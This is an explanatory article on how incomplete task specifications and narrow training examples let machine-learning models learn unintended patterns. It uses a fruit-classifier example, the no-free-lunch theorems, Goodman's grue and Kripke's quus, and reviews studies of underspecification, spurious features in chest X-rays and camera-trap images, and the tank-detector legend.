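# Specifying what an AI should learn from its training: how incomplete task definitions and narrow examples produce unintended patterns

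## What does a learner have to go on when it is taught by example?

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence is built this way, from image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, to large language models, which read and write text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that, unlike in ordinary software engineering, developers supply data, the program finds patterns in it, and an algorithm changes the program's internal settings whenever it makes a mistake in training, so that it does better.

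The person who supplies the examples (the teacher) has a particular task in mind. The program being trained (the learner) has access to that task only through the instructions, examples, labels and feedback the teacher gives it, which together make up the *task specification*. The learner ends up with a way of answering that agrees with the examples but may differ from the teacher's, and the difference can stay hidden until an input turns up that the examples did not cover. This can happen with programs that only classify things and with systems that act, such as robots.

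### What training does

The most common form of machine learning is supervised learning, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, explain with photographs of houses, cars, people and pets. Each photograph comes with a *label*, its correct category. The program, or *model*, turns the photograph's pixels into a score for every category, and a formula measures how far those scores are from the right ones. The model contains adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights, and a typical system in 2015 might have had hundreds of millions of them. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with the next few photographs until the average error stops falling.

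In symbols, let x₁ to xₙ be the photographs, y₁ to yₙ their labels, θ the parameters, and f(x; θ) the model's answer to a photograph x. Training looks for a θ that makes the average error, or *loss*, small:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the error on a single example. Each training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss for every parameter and η, the learning rate, sets the step size.

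The formula includes the photographs and their labels, but not what the teacher wanted. If two settings of the parameters give the same scores on all n photographs, they have exactly the same loss, even if they would score photograph n + 1 differently. The name of the category has no effect on training either. A classifier for fruit has one output for "fruit" and another for "not fruit", and renaming them "A" and "B" would leave every step of training the same. The teacher also has some influence through her choice of the model's design, but the design doesn't describe fruit either.

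### Peaches, cherries, blueberries, watermelons

Suppose a teacher wants a model that recognises fruit. She collects photographs of peaches, cherries, blueberries and watermelons from American farms and labels each one "fruit". These are her *positive* examples. For *negative* examples, she photographs household objects such as kettles, chairs and lamps, and labels each one "not fruit".

A *rule* is any way a learner might assign answers to inputs. (Researchers also call this a *hypothesis* or a *concept*.) The *intended rule* is the one the teacher wants the model to learn, here "is a fruit". At least two narrower rules give the same answers as the intended rule on every photograph she took.

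| Input | "Fruit" | "Summer fruit" | "Summer fruit grown in the US" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach from an American farm (in training) | yes | yes | yes |
| Kettle (in training) | no | no | no |
| Banana | yes | no | no |
| Winter orange | yes | no | no |
| Imported mango | yes | yes | no |

The banana gets a "no" in the middle column because it ripens all year round, not just in summer. All the training photographs resemble the first two rows, where the columns agree. A banana or a winter orange distinguishes "fruit" from the two narrower rules, but it takes something like the mango to distinguish the narrower rules from each other. "Summer fruit" and "summer fruit grown in the US" are both *unintended patterns* because they fit the training examples but differ from the intended rule on other inputs.

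A photograph shows neither a harvest date nor a country of origin, so a model could hardly learn rules about them directly. It could learn something visible that goes with them, such as a grower's sticker, a certain kind of crate or the look of an orchard in July. If the teacher took all the fruit pictures outdoors and all the others indoors, the model could tell the two groups apart by daylight alone.

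A *feature* is any property of the input that a rule can use. Sometimes a person picks the features in advance. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model predicts students' test scores from three columns of a table: temperature, humidity and air pressure. A teacher who thought humidity irrelevant could delete that column. Photographs do not come with such a table. The model learns its features from the data instead of having engineers design them, which LeCun and colleagues regard as the key aspect of deep learning. This saves a lot of work, but it also means the fruit teacher cannot exclude season by deleting a column.

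A *spurious feature* is one that goes with the right answer in the training examples but does not make it right. According to *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), features that predict the label in training may become irrelevant or misleading on other kinds of data. Daylight is a spurious feature that could become either. It would be irrelevant in a supermarket, where apples and kettles sit under the same lamps, and misleading in a garden, where chairs stand in the sun too.

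Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the teacher wants. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the teacher were building an app to promote local summer produce, she would want the learner to use season and origin, and she could train it on the same photographs with the same "yes" and "no" labels. The learner could not tell from them which of the two teachers it had.

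### Why the usual test does not help

The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, in this case certain farms in certain months, plus one house. Inputs unlike those from this source, such as the banana, are *out of distribution*. Before trusting a model, developers normally give it a *held-out test*, which uses examples they kept back from training. LeCun and colleagues say this test is meant to measure whether the model gives sensible answers to inputs it has never seen.

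But as Geirhos and colleagues explain, the standard practice is to split one collection at random, so the training and test parts come from the same distribution. Say the fruit teacher has a thousand photographs and keeps back two hundred. Those two hundred show more peaches and kettles. A model that has learned "summer fruit grown in the US" and one that has learned "fruit" both get all of them right. Researchers call this *underspecification*, meaning that several rules fit the specification equally well but disagree on new inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents it in practical systems, including ones for medical imaging and language processing.

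### Meaning, instruction and examples

So far the learner has had only photographs and labels. Many learners also get an instruction in words. What the teacher means, how she words it, and which examples she gives are then three separate things, and any two of them may not match.

A teacher's wording may not make the meaning clear. If the teacher asks for "fruit", the learner can't tell from that word alone whether to include tomatoes, which are fruit to a botanist but usually not to a cook. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) give the example of asking for a table of world records for the 200m dash, which leaves open what the table should include and how to lay it out. They add that even after careful clarification, it can be difficult to understand exactly what someone wants.

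The table above shows the gap between what a teacher means and what the examples convey. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, gives a similar example with cats. People know from experience that wild cats are cats, but it may be impossible to infer this from a training set that contains only house cats and dogs. Teachers easily overlook this gap, probably because they look at their own examples with the answer already in mind. A peach next to a kettle seems to make the point clearly to someone who is already thinking "fruit".

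The third gap is between wording and examples. The word "fruit" covers bananas, but a collection of American summer fruit contains none. A learner given both must decide whether the collection illustrates the word or narrows it. Either reading can be reasonable. A guest who points at a bowl of cherries and asks for "some fruit, like these" may well not want a banana. The difference can also be useful, because examples can supply what the wording lacks. Brown and colleagues observe that the content or format of a task is sometimes hard to communicate without an example.

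A plain image classifier receives no instruction, so the only possible gap is between what its designers mean and what its examples show. A language model can have all three gaps, because its instructions may also differ from the intended meaning and from the examples.

### Examples in training and examples in a prompt

Another difference from the fruit classifier is that developers first *pre-train* a language model on an immense quantity of text, which gives it broad information and some command of words such as "fruit". After that, there are two ways to give it a task by example.

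One is *fine-tuning*, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as a training step that starts from a pre-trained model and adds information specific to a task or domain. It works like the training described above but uses a smaller and usually narrower set of examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, according to Brown and colleagues. The changes to the model's parameters remain after training ends.

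The other way is to put the examples into the *prompt*, the text a model receives as input when someone uses it. A prompt might list peach, cherry, blueberry and watermelon with a "yes" after each, kettle and chair with a "no", and then banana with a blank. The model fills in the blank by predicting what comes next. Brown and colleagues tested this on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, usually with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. They changed none of the parameters, so the model was the same afterward as before. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and examples in a prompt to an open-book one.

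The list in the prompt is as incomplete as the photographs were, and the same three rules fit it, but the model may interpret it differently. Brown and colleagues argue that models can exploit spurious correlations more when they are more powerful and their training distribution is narrower. Fine-tuning a large model on a small, uniform set would then be especially risky. They based this argument on earlier work and gave it as a reason to study prompts, but did not test it by fine-tuning GPT-3.

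Later comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning have had mixed results. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models given the same information both ways can generalise more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open-source models of up to 13 billion parameters on artificial languages, which are sets of meaningless strings generated by a grammar. Fine-tuning generally worked better on new strings from the language in the examples. The two methods did equally well on strings from other languages, and both succeeded only when the other language was close to the first. The two studies tested rather different abilities, so both results can be correct. Neither study gives a teacher reason to think that moving her four fruits from a training set to a prompt will make the task clear.

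### Neither wrong labels nor too little learning

In the fruit example, the model rejects a banana even though every label is correct, so the teacher would find nothing to change by rechecking them. Labels do sometimes contain mistakes. If she had accidentally marked some peaches "not fruit", training would have pushed the model towards that mistake, and correcting the labels would be the remedy.

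In *Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too*, an article for young readers, Weiss, Har-Shalom and Shifman (2025) illustrate this with six photographs of horses on grass and six of camels in the desert, all correctly labelled. The rule "desert means camel, grass means horse" gets all twelve right. They also gave a popular image-description website two pictures with different backgrounds, each showing one horse and one camel. The site described one picture as two horses and the other as two camels. They could not look inside the tool, so they say only that it may have learned a rule of this kind.

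Learning too little is a different problem from learning an unintended pattern of the kind discussed here. Geirhos and colleagues sort rules by the tests they pass, which helps separate the two. Some rules fail on the training examples, as "is red" would in the fruit lesson because it excludes the teacher's blueberries. More training may fix this. Other rules fit the training examples but fail the held-out test, as when a model has in effect memorised individual photographs. This is *overfitting*, and more photographs may fix it. The unintended patterns discussed here pass both tests and fail only out of distribution.

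Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The pictures could be sorted by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and location, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned to sort by location, and more training on the same pictures would have given it no reason to switch to shape, because nothing in those pictures distinguished the two rules.

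Training on more examples does not remove the problem either. Weiss and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the leading image-recognition models of the time were more than 80% accurate on ordinary pictures from the internet but 35% accurate when the object appeared against a different background. One of the models that relied on the background had trained on hundreds of millions of images.

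## Why do the same examples fit so many rules?

The teacher's photographs fit "fruit", "summer fruit" and "summer fruit grown in the US" equally well. The number of other rules that fit depends on which features a rule may use. If there are only a few features, we can count every rule that fits.

### Counting the rules

Suppose each item is described by three yes/no features: whether it is a fruit (F), whether it belongs to summer (S) and whether it grew in the US (U). There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of item. A rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This setup makes the learner's task easier by supplying "is a fruit" as a feature, which no camera records.

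The teacher has shown only two of the eight kinds. Her fruit has all three features and gets a "yes". Her household objects have none of them and get a "no". Each of the other six kinds could be a "yes" or a "no", so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit everything she has shown.

Many of the 64 rules are absurd. Under one, the answer is "yes" for American summer fruit and French sunflowers and "no" for everything else. So suppose we allow only *conjunctions*, rules that require one or more of the features and ignore the rest. Seven rules still fit: F alone, S alone, U alone, F and S, F and U, S and U, and all three together.

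| Item | F | S | U | Teacher's label | "Yes" among the 64 rules | "Yes" among the 7 conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach from an American farm | yes | yes | yes | yes | 64 | 7 |
| Imported mango | yes | yes | no | none | 32 | 3 |
| Winter orange from Florida | yes | no | yes | none | 32 | 3 |
| Imported banana | yes | no | no | none | 32 | 1 |
| Sunflower from Kansas | no | yes | yes | none | 32 | 3 |
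| Sunflower from France | no | yes | no | none | 32 | 1 |
| Christmas tree from Oregon | no | no | yes | none | 32 | 1 |
| Kettle | no | no | no | no | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the seven conjunctions, F, labels the banana "yes", so a learner that picked among them at random would get the banana wrong six times out of seven.

If the teacher adds a million more photographs of American peaches and household kettles, all 64 rules will still fit, because each one gives every new peach a "yes" and every new kettle a "no". She can eliminate a rule only by labeling an item that it gets wrong, and that has to be a new kind of item, such as a banana.

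In general, n yes/no features give 2ⁿ kinds of item and 2^(2ⁿ) rules. If the teacher has labelled k different kinds, 2^(2ⁿ − k) rules still fit. Each new kind she labels halves the number of rules that fit, so she would have to label every kind to get down to one. The online essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* uses the example of forty features, which give more than a trillion kinds of item. The number of rules is two raised to that number. Forty features take five bytes to store, far less than a photograph.

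The number of conjunctions also grows, though much more slowly. If ten features always went together in the teacher's pictures, instead of three, 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 conjunctions would fit. Features such as daylight, leaves, crates and growers' stickers could easily bring the total to ten.

### No free lunch

In the table, the 64 rules split evenly, 32 to 32, on every item the teacher has not labelled. A learner that treated all the rules alike would have no reason to say "yes" to a banana rather than "no". In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general results of this kind, now known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal that differ in temperature, colour and smell. Their example also has 8 kinds and 256 rules.

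The argument works for fruit as follows. Take any learner at all. After training, it has some answer for each of the six unlabelled kinds. Compare those answers with each of the 64 rules that could be the true one. Exactly one rule agrees with the learner on all six kinds. Six rules disagree with it on one kind, 15 on two, 20 on three, 15 on four, 6 on five and one on all six. The average is three errors out of six. A learner with different answers would disagree with different rules, but the numbers would be the same. In symbols, with f* for the true rule and A(S) for the rule that learning algorithm A picks from training sample S:

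E[error of A(S) on items outside S] = 1/2, averaging over all possible f* with equal weight

This holds for every algorithm A, including perverse ones. Developers often choose between methods by *cross-validation*, which means testing each on held-out data and taking the best. By the theorem, taking the worst would do equally well on average. Having a person choose does not help either. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that a scientist who tests her favourite methods and uses the winner is herself a learning algorithm, so the theorem also applies to her.

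This all depends on the words "with equal weight", which amount to assuming that somebody chose the correct label for each kind of item by tossing a coin. The label on a peach would then carry no information about the label on a mango. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 reply in which Rao and colleagues describe this as a universe where learning is impossible. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) makes the same point and concludes that learning can succeed only if we exclude such artificial cases.

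Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one algorithm needs a formal reason for thinking that the world suits it. He did not claim that all algorithms do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert should justify the equal weights and has not done so. They seem right, since nobody thinks the labels on fruit are independent coin tosses.

A weaker result holds without the equal weights. Any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. If the true rule gives the opposite of the learner's answer for each of the six unlabelled kinds, the learner is wrong on all six, while a learner that always picks that rule is right. So a learner that goes beyond its examples has to favour some rules over others. This preference is called *inductive bias*, and no inductive bias is right in every situation.

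Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that a person has chosen. The mathematical guarantees for these methods are relative to that set. Limiting the fruit learner to conjunctions is one such choice.

### Rules that no real learner would consider

One objection to the count is that real learners never consider most of these rules. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* quantifies this with an example adapted from a textbook, in which a program learns which days are good for tennis. The program describes each day by its sky, temperature, humidity and wind, which allows 24 kinds of day and therefore 16,777,216 possible rules. Only 109 of these are conjunctions, including one that rejects every day. The essay concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", because limits set in advance exclude far more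 rules than evidence does.

Such limits also make learning fast. One more two-valued feature raises the number of conjunctions to 325, but if each example ruled out half of those remaining, about nine examples could be enough to find the right one. So the objection refutes the idea that learning is hopeless when a huge number of rules fit the examples.

But limiting the candidate rules does not help the fruit teacher much. The seven conjunctions are all short, natural rules, and they still give different answers for the banana. Nine examples are enough only if each one divides the remaining candidates, and another peach never divides them. The limits can also exclude the right answer. "Sunny or warm" is a sensible rule for tennis days, but it is not a conjunction, so a learner limited to conjunctions could never learn it.

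### Grue

Another problem with relying on short rules is that a rule's length depends on the vocabulary. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1983) contains the classic statement of this problem. A thing is *grue* if people examine it before some future time t and it is green, or if they do not and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald first examined after t.

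Goodman was criticising David Hume's account of prediction, which held that a valid prediction extends a regularity in past experience. He objected that this account is useless unless it specifies which regularities to extend, because "you can find them anywhere". Even someone who knew for certain that extending past patterns was justified would not know which pattern to extend.

In the count above, we assumed that F, S and U were the right features. A learner could instead have a feature G in place of F, where G is "yes" for summer fruit and for things that are neither fruit nor of summer, and "no" for everything else. G, S and U carry the same information as F, S and U, because an item is a fruit exactly when its answers for G and S match. There are still 256 rules, and the same 64 fit the photographs.

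The conjunctions, however, are different. G alone no longer fits, because a kettle has it. Six conjunctions do fit: S, U, G and S, G and U, S and U, and all three. "G and S" is equivalent to the old "summer fruit", but the old "fruit" is now "G and S, or neither G nor S", which is not a conjunction. A learner that used this vocabulary and considered only conjunctions could easily learn "summer fruit" but never "fruit".

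G looks contrived to us, as grue does, because we have the word "fruit" and use it all the time. Goodman thought the line between valid and invalid predictions depends on how people have used words to describe and anticipate the world. That may explain why a child who shares the teacher's language goes on to call a banana a fruit. It is less reassuring about an image classifier, which starts without a language and has to form its own features from pixels.

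### Quus

The count and the grue problem both rest on the assumption that the teacher has a definite rule in mind. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a doubt about that assumption in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he describes the paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any course of action can be made to accord with the rule. Saul Kripke's 1982 reading of the passage is the best known, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains it in detail.

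Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. Perhaps she meant *quus*, written ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All her past sums fit both functions. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 and that her memory is in order, but he asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. She never gave herself an instruction about 68 and 57, so she can't point to one. The problem isn't limited to arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of a *tabair*, which is either a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a chair that is. Someone who has never thought about the Eiffel Tower has used the word "table" in a way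 that fits both meanings.

This puts the fruit teacher in the same position as her learner. She has applied the word "fruit" to a limited number of things in her life, and many rules fit those uses.

The natural reply is that she meant plus because she would have said 125 if asked. Kripke objected that people can answer only finitely many questions and are also disposed to make mistakes. He attributed to Wittgenstein, without endorsing it, the solution that we may say a speaker means plus when her answers agree often enough with her community's. According to Verheggen, most commentators rejected this as a reading of Wittgenstein, but many thought the problem was real even if it wasn't Wittgenstein's, and it remains unresolved. James Shaw, a contributor to Verheggen's book, argues that the speaker meant addition because it is the most regular way to continue her past answers. A machine learner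 also needs a preference for regular continuations.

People can teach a machine without first settling what fact makes an answer the intended one. If the teacher would say "yes" to a banana without hesitation, a model that says "no" has failed to do what she wanted. But there may be items she has never thought about and could not decide on if asked, and for those there may be no intended answer for the learner to find.

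### Underspecification in trained models

Real learning algorithms favor some rules over others, and real photographs have many more than three features, so the number of rules that fit the examples does not by itself show that trained models will differ in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether they do.

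Their definition applies to a whole *pipeline*, meaning the design of the model, the training data, the training procedure and the held-out test. Write P for the training distribution and f for a trained model, which they call a predictor. The *risk* of f is its expected error on inputs from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], for an input X and its label Y drawn from P

A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar, nearly minimal risk. If these predictors behave differently on inputs from another source, the pipeline may return one that does badly there even though it could have returned one that does well.

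This can happen even when the model is exactly right, as in a simple model of epidemics. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 per day if β is 0.5 per day and D is 5 days, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10, so early case numbers can't be used to tell these pairs apart. D'Amour and colleagues showed that pairs of values with the same early curve could predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and that the starting guess for D determined which pair the program returned.

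They distinguished this from cases in which the training data reward the wrong rule. In one study they cite, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse in training. Identically trained models should all share a fault like that, but they may differ when the data don't favor one rule over another.

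In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, a number that fixes chance choices such as the starting weights. They averaged 75.9% correct on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The standard deviation depended on the kind of damage, and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on damaged ones.

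A larger model, first trained on a much bigger image collection, was more accurate on all of these tests, but its copies still varied. On photographs with altered contrast, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

In another experiment, researchers pre-trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times with different seeds. They fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models did about equally well, and their scores correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. They compared these differences in ratings with the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, so some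 relied much more on gender than others. More accurate models relied on it only slightly more, if at all, which suggests that the task did not require it.

These systems date from 2020, and the differences may not be the same size in newer ones. Others had already observed wide variation between seeds, but Teney and colleagues, in *Predicting is not Understanding*, were surprised mainly by how common it was. They also found that changing the seed does not always produce very different models, so they trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same features. Three models trained this way to answer questions about pictures gave the same answers to most training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the image.

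This limits what the 2020 experiments could detect. Differences between copies of a model show that the pipeline was underspecified, but copies that agree may all have learned the same unintended pattern, as fifty fruit classifiers might all learn to rely on daylight. D'Amour and colleagues say that their method underestimates the problem.

### Why a larger held-out test does not help

A larger held-out test only estimates R(f) more precisely, and R(f) is zero for all 64 rules in the fruit example. A perfect score is equally probable under all of these rules, so it is no evidence of which one the model has learned.

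Real collections are rarely so uniform. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows a winter orange, correctly labelled "fruit". The rule "summer fruit" now has a risk of 0.001, and "fruit" has a risk of zero. If the teacher holds back 200 photographs for testing, the chance that they include no winter orange is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. If they include one, a model that has learned "summer fruit" will probably score 99.5%, and she may well dismiss the single error as noise. In a shop in January, the same model could reject most of the fruit.

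Held-out scores can help predict how a model will do elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues cite work in which larger models trained on more data improved on both ordinary and unusual images. Among 30 copies of their own larger image model, those that did better on ordinary photographs tended to do better on photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.22, which could have been chance. Teney and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on held-out scores to choose a model for new conditions without further assumptions. For the fruit teacher, one such assumption would be that season makes no difference to whether something is a fruit. She knows this, but her training and held-out photographs don't show it.

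## How do we find out which pattern a model has learned?

The fruit teacher can't find out from held-out photographs which rule her model has learned, so she needs other evidence. She could show the model a banana, try it at a market abroad, or work out which part of a picture its answer depends on. She could also pay people to try to fool it, or compare the numbers inside it before and after training. Researchers have tried all of these methods, and each can miss patterns that another would reveal.

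### The tank story

The best-known example of an unintended pattern is probably a legend. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, told a version in which the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then classified another 100 photographs correctly, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it on new ones. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky added that he had never found an original source.

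The writer Gwern looked for a first-hand report of the tank story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ in nearly every detail. In some, the tanks appear in sunshine, and in others under cloud. In still others, the clue is the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. None of the versions leads back to a first-hand report, and the citations go back only as far as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published the story in 1992.

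Gwern thinks the tank story began with a question at a conference. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. As far as Gwern could find, nobody ever showed that he was right. The talk may have been about a real project whose researchers published a paper in 1964 on spotting tanks in aerial photographs. They removed overall brightness from their images, so their program may not have been able to make this mistake.

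Gwern accepts that such mistakes happen but thinks the tank story exaggerates them. Developers now routinely vary the brightness of training pictures, and large collections include the work of many photographers, so a model is less likely to succeed by using brightness alone. When researchers test a classifier on a different collection, its accuracy usually falls but doesn't collapse. In a 2011 study, a car classifier dropped from 57% to 36%. This is a fair objection to the tank story, but varying the brightness doesn't stop a model from relying on the background or a hospital's equipment, as models did in the better-documented cases.

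### Pulling the features apart

The most direct test uses an input where the intended feature and the suspected spurious one imply different answers. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this with three photographs of cows and a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For another cow by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

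Three photographs can't establish much about the service. For measurements, Beery and colleagues used *camera traps*, cameras fixed in one place that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The background at each site hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest and trained a classifier to recognise 15 kinds of animal, using pictures taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days. They tested it on pictures taken at those ten sites on odd-numbered days, and on pictures from nine sites not used in training, in the same region and with the same species.

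The classifier was wrong on 19.06% of the pictures from familiar sites and 41.04% of those from new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double. This suggests that scenery didn't explain the whole difference, although some background remains inside a crop. The sites also differed in lighting, camera and viewing angle. The overall mix of species was similar, so that probably wasn't the cause. The classifier had evidently learned something particular to the ten familiar sites, but the experiment does not isolate what it was.

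That classifier is now old, but the pictures are still in use. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with photographs from the African savanna to test how well models transfer between continents.

Researchers can also make an unusual picture instead of waiting for one. *RoentMod* is a tool that edits a chest X-ray to add signs of a single disease. Its developers took X-rays with no abnormal findings, added signs of one disease to each, and ran the originals and the edited copies through existing models that check for many diseases at once. The models' ratings for other diseases went up too. Not every such rise is a mistake, because some diseases occur together and an edit may change more than intended. But because each pair shows the same patient, differences between patients or hospitals can't explain the rise.

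All these tests depend on somebody suspecting the right feature. A teacher who has thought about season will test the model with a banana, but if she hasn't noticed that every peach in her photographs has a grower's sticker, she won't think to test it with a peach without one.

### Moving the model somewhere else

Testing a model on data from a new source requires less foresight, because the data may differ in ways nobody thought of. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

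They scored their models by *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All the results below are for X-rays that were not in the model's training data.

| Source of training X-rays | AUC at the NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
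| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues tested the model trained on both hospitals with X-rays from both hospitals mixed together, it scored 0.931, far above its score at either one. The mixture is easier because the hospital is itself a clue. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Imagine a program that ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. In a random pair of one sick and one healthy patient, it is right whenever the sick one is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, which happens about 73% of the time. In about 25% of pairs both patients come from the same hospital, so it can only guess:

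AUC ≈ 0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program. They also trained a model to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai.

This evidence doesn't prove that the pneumonia model used the hospital as a clue, so the researchers varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals and kept everything else as similar as they could. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of these hospitals, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. When the two hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well at Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but not at Indiana. This is good evidence that the model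 was using the difference between the hospitals.

The Indiana results on their own would have been weaker evidence. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the combined model's score there is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). People had labelled the Indiana X-rays, while software had labelled the others from doctors' reports, which could account for part of any difference in scores. The two models that were each trained at one hospital did worse at each other's hospital, but not significantly worse at Indiana. Testing on data from a new source can reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature only if the new source differs from the old one in that feature.

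Another approach is to test whether a model can predict something the image should not reveal. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection, to train models to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate. Since a knee X-ray should not reveal diet, the models must have relied on features that happened to correlate with diet in this collection. According to InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, these included differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. When the researchers tried to remove such clues, the models learned to use others. Healthcare in Europe reports that a model could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

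Hill and colleagues showed that a collection of medical images can contain many spurious features that a model could use. Their experiment cannot show whether a model trained on the same X-rays to diagnose arthritis would use them.

### Finding the part of the picture that matters

Researchers can also examine which parts of the input produced a single answer. A common tool is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that most influence the answer. In one version, the map shows the size of ∂s/∂xᵢ, where s is the model's score for "fruit" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. This measures how quickly the score would change if that pixel's brightness changed slightly.

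Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found a mistake this way in his own project. His team wanted a program to tell 54 classes of insect apart. Students photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. The bubbles that formed in the alcohol looked different from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich advised photographing specimens in random order even when there is no obvious reason to.

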